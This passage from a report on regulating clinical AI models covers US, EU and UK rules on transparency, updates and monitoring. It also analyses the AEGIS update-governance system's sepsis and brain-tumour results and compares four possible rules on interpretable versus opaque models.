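2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single laboratory results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA reads the fourth condition more loosely than its wording, which seems to require interpretable models. It recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which patients' data they used and how well it performed. The general approach can be anything from an expert panel to machine learning. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected inputs. A doctor who has read the account may still be unable to follow the model's calculation for a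 patient, so a vendor could argue that an opaque model qualifies. However, the guidance isn't binding, and a court might read the statute more strictly.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA's example is a heart-risk score based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a version that predicts future cardiovascular events in general, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. An alarm that predicts sepsis within hours is therefore very probably a device, even if it only adds up ten numbers. Software that reads mammograms is always a device because it analyses images.

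Software that doctors can review is exempt from the FDA's check on whether it works, even though a perfectly readable rule can be dangerous, as the asthma rule was.

### FDA guidance on devices and their updates

For software that counts as a medical device, the FDA mainly looks for evidence of safety and performance. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a product's whole life. The agency says companies should describe the model and its data, report results for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. The draft doesn't call for interpretable models.

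A company can also ask the FDA to approve changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Under guidance from August 2025, changes that stay within an approved plan need no new submission (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). A vendor could, for example, retrain its sepsis model every year as long as sensitivity stayed above an agreed minimum.

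A gradual decline in a model's accuracy is harder to regulate. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and others of 943 adverse events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The FDA's database collects reports of individual incidents, and a gradual decline doesn't count as one.

### The end of model cards in health records

Many hospitals get their prediction tools from the company that supplies their electronic records, as with Epic's sepsis model. A separate federal rule covers tools supplied with certified record systems, which support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Developers must provide a set of details about each of these tools, which officials call an AI "model card" (Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026)).

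This requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed to "fully remove" it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep it (TechTarget, *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts but went ahead with this one. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 28 December. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools (Legal 500, *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). The government expects the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, to save more than $1.5 billion (Legal 500, *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026).

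Model cards gave small hospitals basic facts about a tool without their having to negotiate for them, though the cards did not make the model interpretable. From January, these hospitals will have to ask for those facts in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have duties under such contracts, FDA rules and laws against discrimination.

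### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, a medical AI product has to satisfy two binding laws, the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which would normally include both a sepsis score and a mammogram reader. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 13, transparency.** The hospital must be able "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy and its known risks, and must describe any features that help explain its output "where applicable".
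- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy and robustness.** The system must perform at an "appropriate" level and cope with errors as well as possible. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples.

Interpreting an output is much easier than following the calculation behind it. A radiologist who knows that a score of 10 means a high risk of cancer, and how often that score is wrong, can arguably interpret the output as Article 13 requires. Article 15 requires measures against attacks but not a robustness certificate. Bakumenko and colleagues describe the Act as based on principles rather than detailed prescriptions, and *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* lists explainability among the requirements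 that remain uncertain. Technical standards or a court could still make the Act stricter than its wording suggests.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

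Under Article 43, a company would not need a new assessment for changes it has planned and documented in advance. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the EU has no procedure equivalent to the FDA's change plans and that it is still unclear which changes are "substantial" enough to need reassessment.

### The UK commission

In the UK, a national commission set up by the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published its advice on regulating healthcare AI on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new models to start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through their performance. It also recommends continuous monitoring, a public way to look up safety problems and stronger enforcement powers. These are only recommendations, and a government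 response will follow (MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026)).

The headline recommendations concern how models perform and whether patients know that AI is involved in their care, and none favors interpretable models. The 78 members of the public who discussed regulation in workshops for the commission also put accuracy first, and they treated human oversight as a critical condition.

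### Who pays for local testing

In the United States, the hospitals that use a model are mostly responsible for testing it locally. In guidelines issued in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI asked each hospital to validate its AI tools and keep monitoring them. Following the guidelines is not yet a condition of accreditation, but in almost every state a hospital needs accreditation to bill the main public insurance programmes.

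Law professor Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that vetting one complex algorithm properly can cost $300,000 to $500,000. This is an estimate he heard from people at large hospital systems, not a study result. If it's right, 100 hospitals that each tested the same product would spend $30 million to $50 million, much of it on repeating one another's work. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could not afford even one such test. Cohen would prefer more central testing and shared results. The Biden administration planned private "assurance labs" to do this, but the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the approach.

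HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the UK commission would use contracts to set out what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do to control risks, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden. Hospitals would also share what they learn, which could reduce duplication. But a small hospital may have little power to make a large vendor accept costly duties.

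### AEGIS and updates approved by rule

AEGIS is an example of how monitoring by fixed rules could work. Afdideh and colleagues, mainly at the Karolinska Institutet, designed it to decide whether a retrained model may replace the one in use, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. The system tests every new version on a fixed "golden" set of patients kept out of training. It also compares the inputs from each new batch of patients with those from earlier batches.

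For a sepsis model, the March preprint by Afdideh and colleagues sets out these steps, and the system stops at the first that applies:

1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if it only just clears the minimum, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have shifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
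4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm sounds if the version already in use does badly on new patients or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. If it sounds when the new version is fine, the hospital knows to switch quickly.

The researchers ran 11 rounds on public intensive-care records, and designed the later rounds to trigger every kind of decision. The table shows six of them.

| Round | New patients | Sensitivity | Inputs that shifted | Decision |
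| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | Approve with extra monitoring |
| 7 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 with extreme values | 0.697 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.824 | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 with corrupted data | 0.428 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

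The last round is a good argument for explicit minimums. Sensitivity collapsed, but AUROC was still 0.912, so a hospital tracking only AUROC would have noticed almost nothing.

In round 8, the system approved a version whose sensitivity was lower than that of the round 7 version and further below that of the first approved version than step 2 allows. The steps in the preprint don't explain this approval. Step 3 also has a gap, because it applies only when up to 70% of the inputs have shifted. If 80% shifted, neither step 3 nor the drift alarm would be triggered, so a larger shift could lead to a more lenient decision. A monotonicity check like those described earlier would catch this gap.

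The minimums also allow a model to get worse in other ways. Between rounds 0 and 9, specificity fell from 0.933 to 0.856, which more than doubled the false alarm rate. The system approved the version because the threshold for review was 0.60.

The drop that sent round 7 to clinicians could also be due to chance. If 8.8% of the 4,067 patients in the golden set have sepsis, as in the first training data, that is about 360 patients, and the drop amounts to seven or eight. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500 but used simple cutoffs here because they considered the golden set large enough.

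They also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients or more, it detected every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. But the score measures only changes in inputs. If hospitals stopped sending asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, more of them would die, but the score would not change because their charts on admission would look the same.

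In a second demonstration, AEGIS governed a network that outlines brain tumours. The best version had a Dice score of 0.742 on a golden set of scans taken after treatment. As the researchers added more scans taken before surgery to the training data, the next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723 on the golden set. AEGIS rejected all five for falling below the best version, although four of them scored at least 0.90 on new scans from before surgery. Rejecting them protects patients scanned after treatment, but a hospital that mainly scans people before surgery might want one of the rejected versions, and the rules provide no basis for deciding which group matters more.

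The sepsis demonstration also suggests why monitoring doesn't fully replace inspecting a model. One of the most influential inputs was the length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The researchers had summarised each complete stay deliberately, to test the rules rather than the model. Still, the system approved eight versions because no step checks whether an input is available when a doctor needs the prediction. In this case, a post hoc explanation from SHAP was enough to identify the input.

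### Four possible rules

Regulators who wanted to go further could choose among four rules. The table shows how each would apply to a sepsis score that uses laboratory results and vital signs, and to an AI system that reads mammograms, like the one in the MASAI trial.

| Rule | Sepsis score | Mammogram reader | Who pays | Easiest way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban opaque models in high-stakes uses | Vendor must publish a readable model | Probably no current product qualifies | Vendor for sepsis, health service for mammograms | Call a huge model "readable" |
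| Rudin's rule: allow an opaque model only if no interpretable one is as accurate | Vendor must show that a serious search found no match | Vendor must compare it with partly readable networks | Mostly the vendor | Search badly |
| Require outcome evidence and monitoring for every model | Trial in several hospitals, then local checks | Trial like MASAI, then tracking of each version | Vendor for trials, hospitals for monitoring | Pick a flattering outcome |
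| Set duties by risk and data type | Rudin's rule plus monitoring | Outcome trial plus monitoring | Vendor and hospitals | Move the product into a lighter class |

A ban on opaque models would barely affect the accuracy of sepsis scores, because readable models of tabular data are nearly as accurate as opaque ones. Publishing the formula for Epic's first sepsis model might have been enough to comply. For mammograms, clinics would have to return to having two radiologists read each scan, which would take more of radiologists' time and probably find fewer cancers. Regulators would also have to define "readable", because a vendor could offer a generalized additive model with 4,000 terms, or a short points score in which one input is the output of a neural network.

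Rudin's rule avoids the damage to mammography but is hard to enforce, because a failed search never proves that no good interpretable model exists. A vendor that wants to keep its black box can compare it with a badly tuned logistic regression. The regulator would need to set the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and have an independent team do the search. The comparison would also require a lot of data. Suppose 10% of patients have sepsis, both models have an AUROC of 0.85 and their errors are closely correlated (0.9). A study would need about 9,500 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that the interpretable model's AUROC is no more than 0.01 lower. A large hospital group has that many records, but a start-up may not.

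The rule would also have to cover cases where someone later finds an interpretable model that performs as well as a product already on sale. Withdrawing the product immediately would disrupt care, but allowing its sale indefinitely would remove most of the reason to keep looking for interpretable models. A deadline for replacing it, perhaps at the next major update, would be a reasonable compromise.

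Requiring outcome evidence deals most directly with what patients care about, and it would expose interpretable models that don't work. But trials are expensive, and nobody stands to profit from paying for one when no company sells the model, as with simple scores like the seizure score 2HELPS2B. Monitoring can make a useful product look bad. If a sepsis alarm prompts early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the records show a false alarm. Monitoring can also be slow. A clinic can count mammogram recalls within weeks but has to wait up to two years to count interval cancers, by which time the vendor may have replaced the software.

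The evidence best supports requirements that vary with risk and data type. Regulators would then require interpretability where it reduces accuracy only slightly, and trials where no interpretable model performs well enough. They could also match robustness tests to likely faults. For example, a sepsis score could be tested against laboratory measurement error, and a mammogram model against blurred images as well as tiny pixel changes.

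The weakness of this approach is that vendors could classify their products to avoid the stricter duties. A vendor could add a heart trace to its sepsis score and claim that the product is no longer tabular. Regulators could then require the vendor to show that the trace improves predictions enough to justify losing a readable model. A vendor could also call its product low-risk, and if vendors can choose their own class, the stricter duties will apply mainly to those that volunteer for them. The UK commission found that many AI products are on sale as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration, and said that some may need more oversight before they are used.
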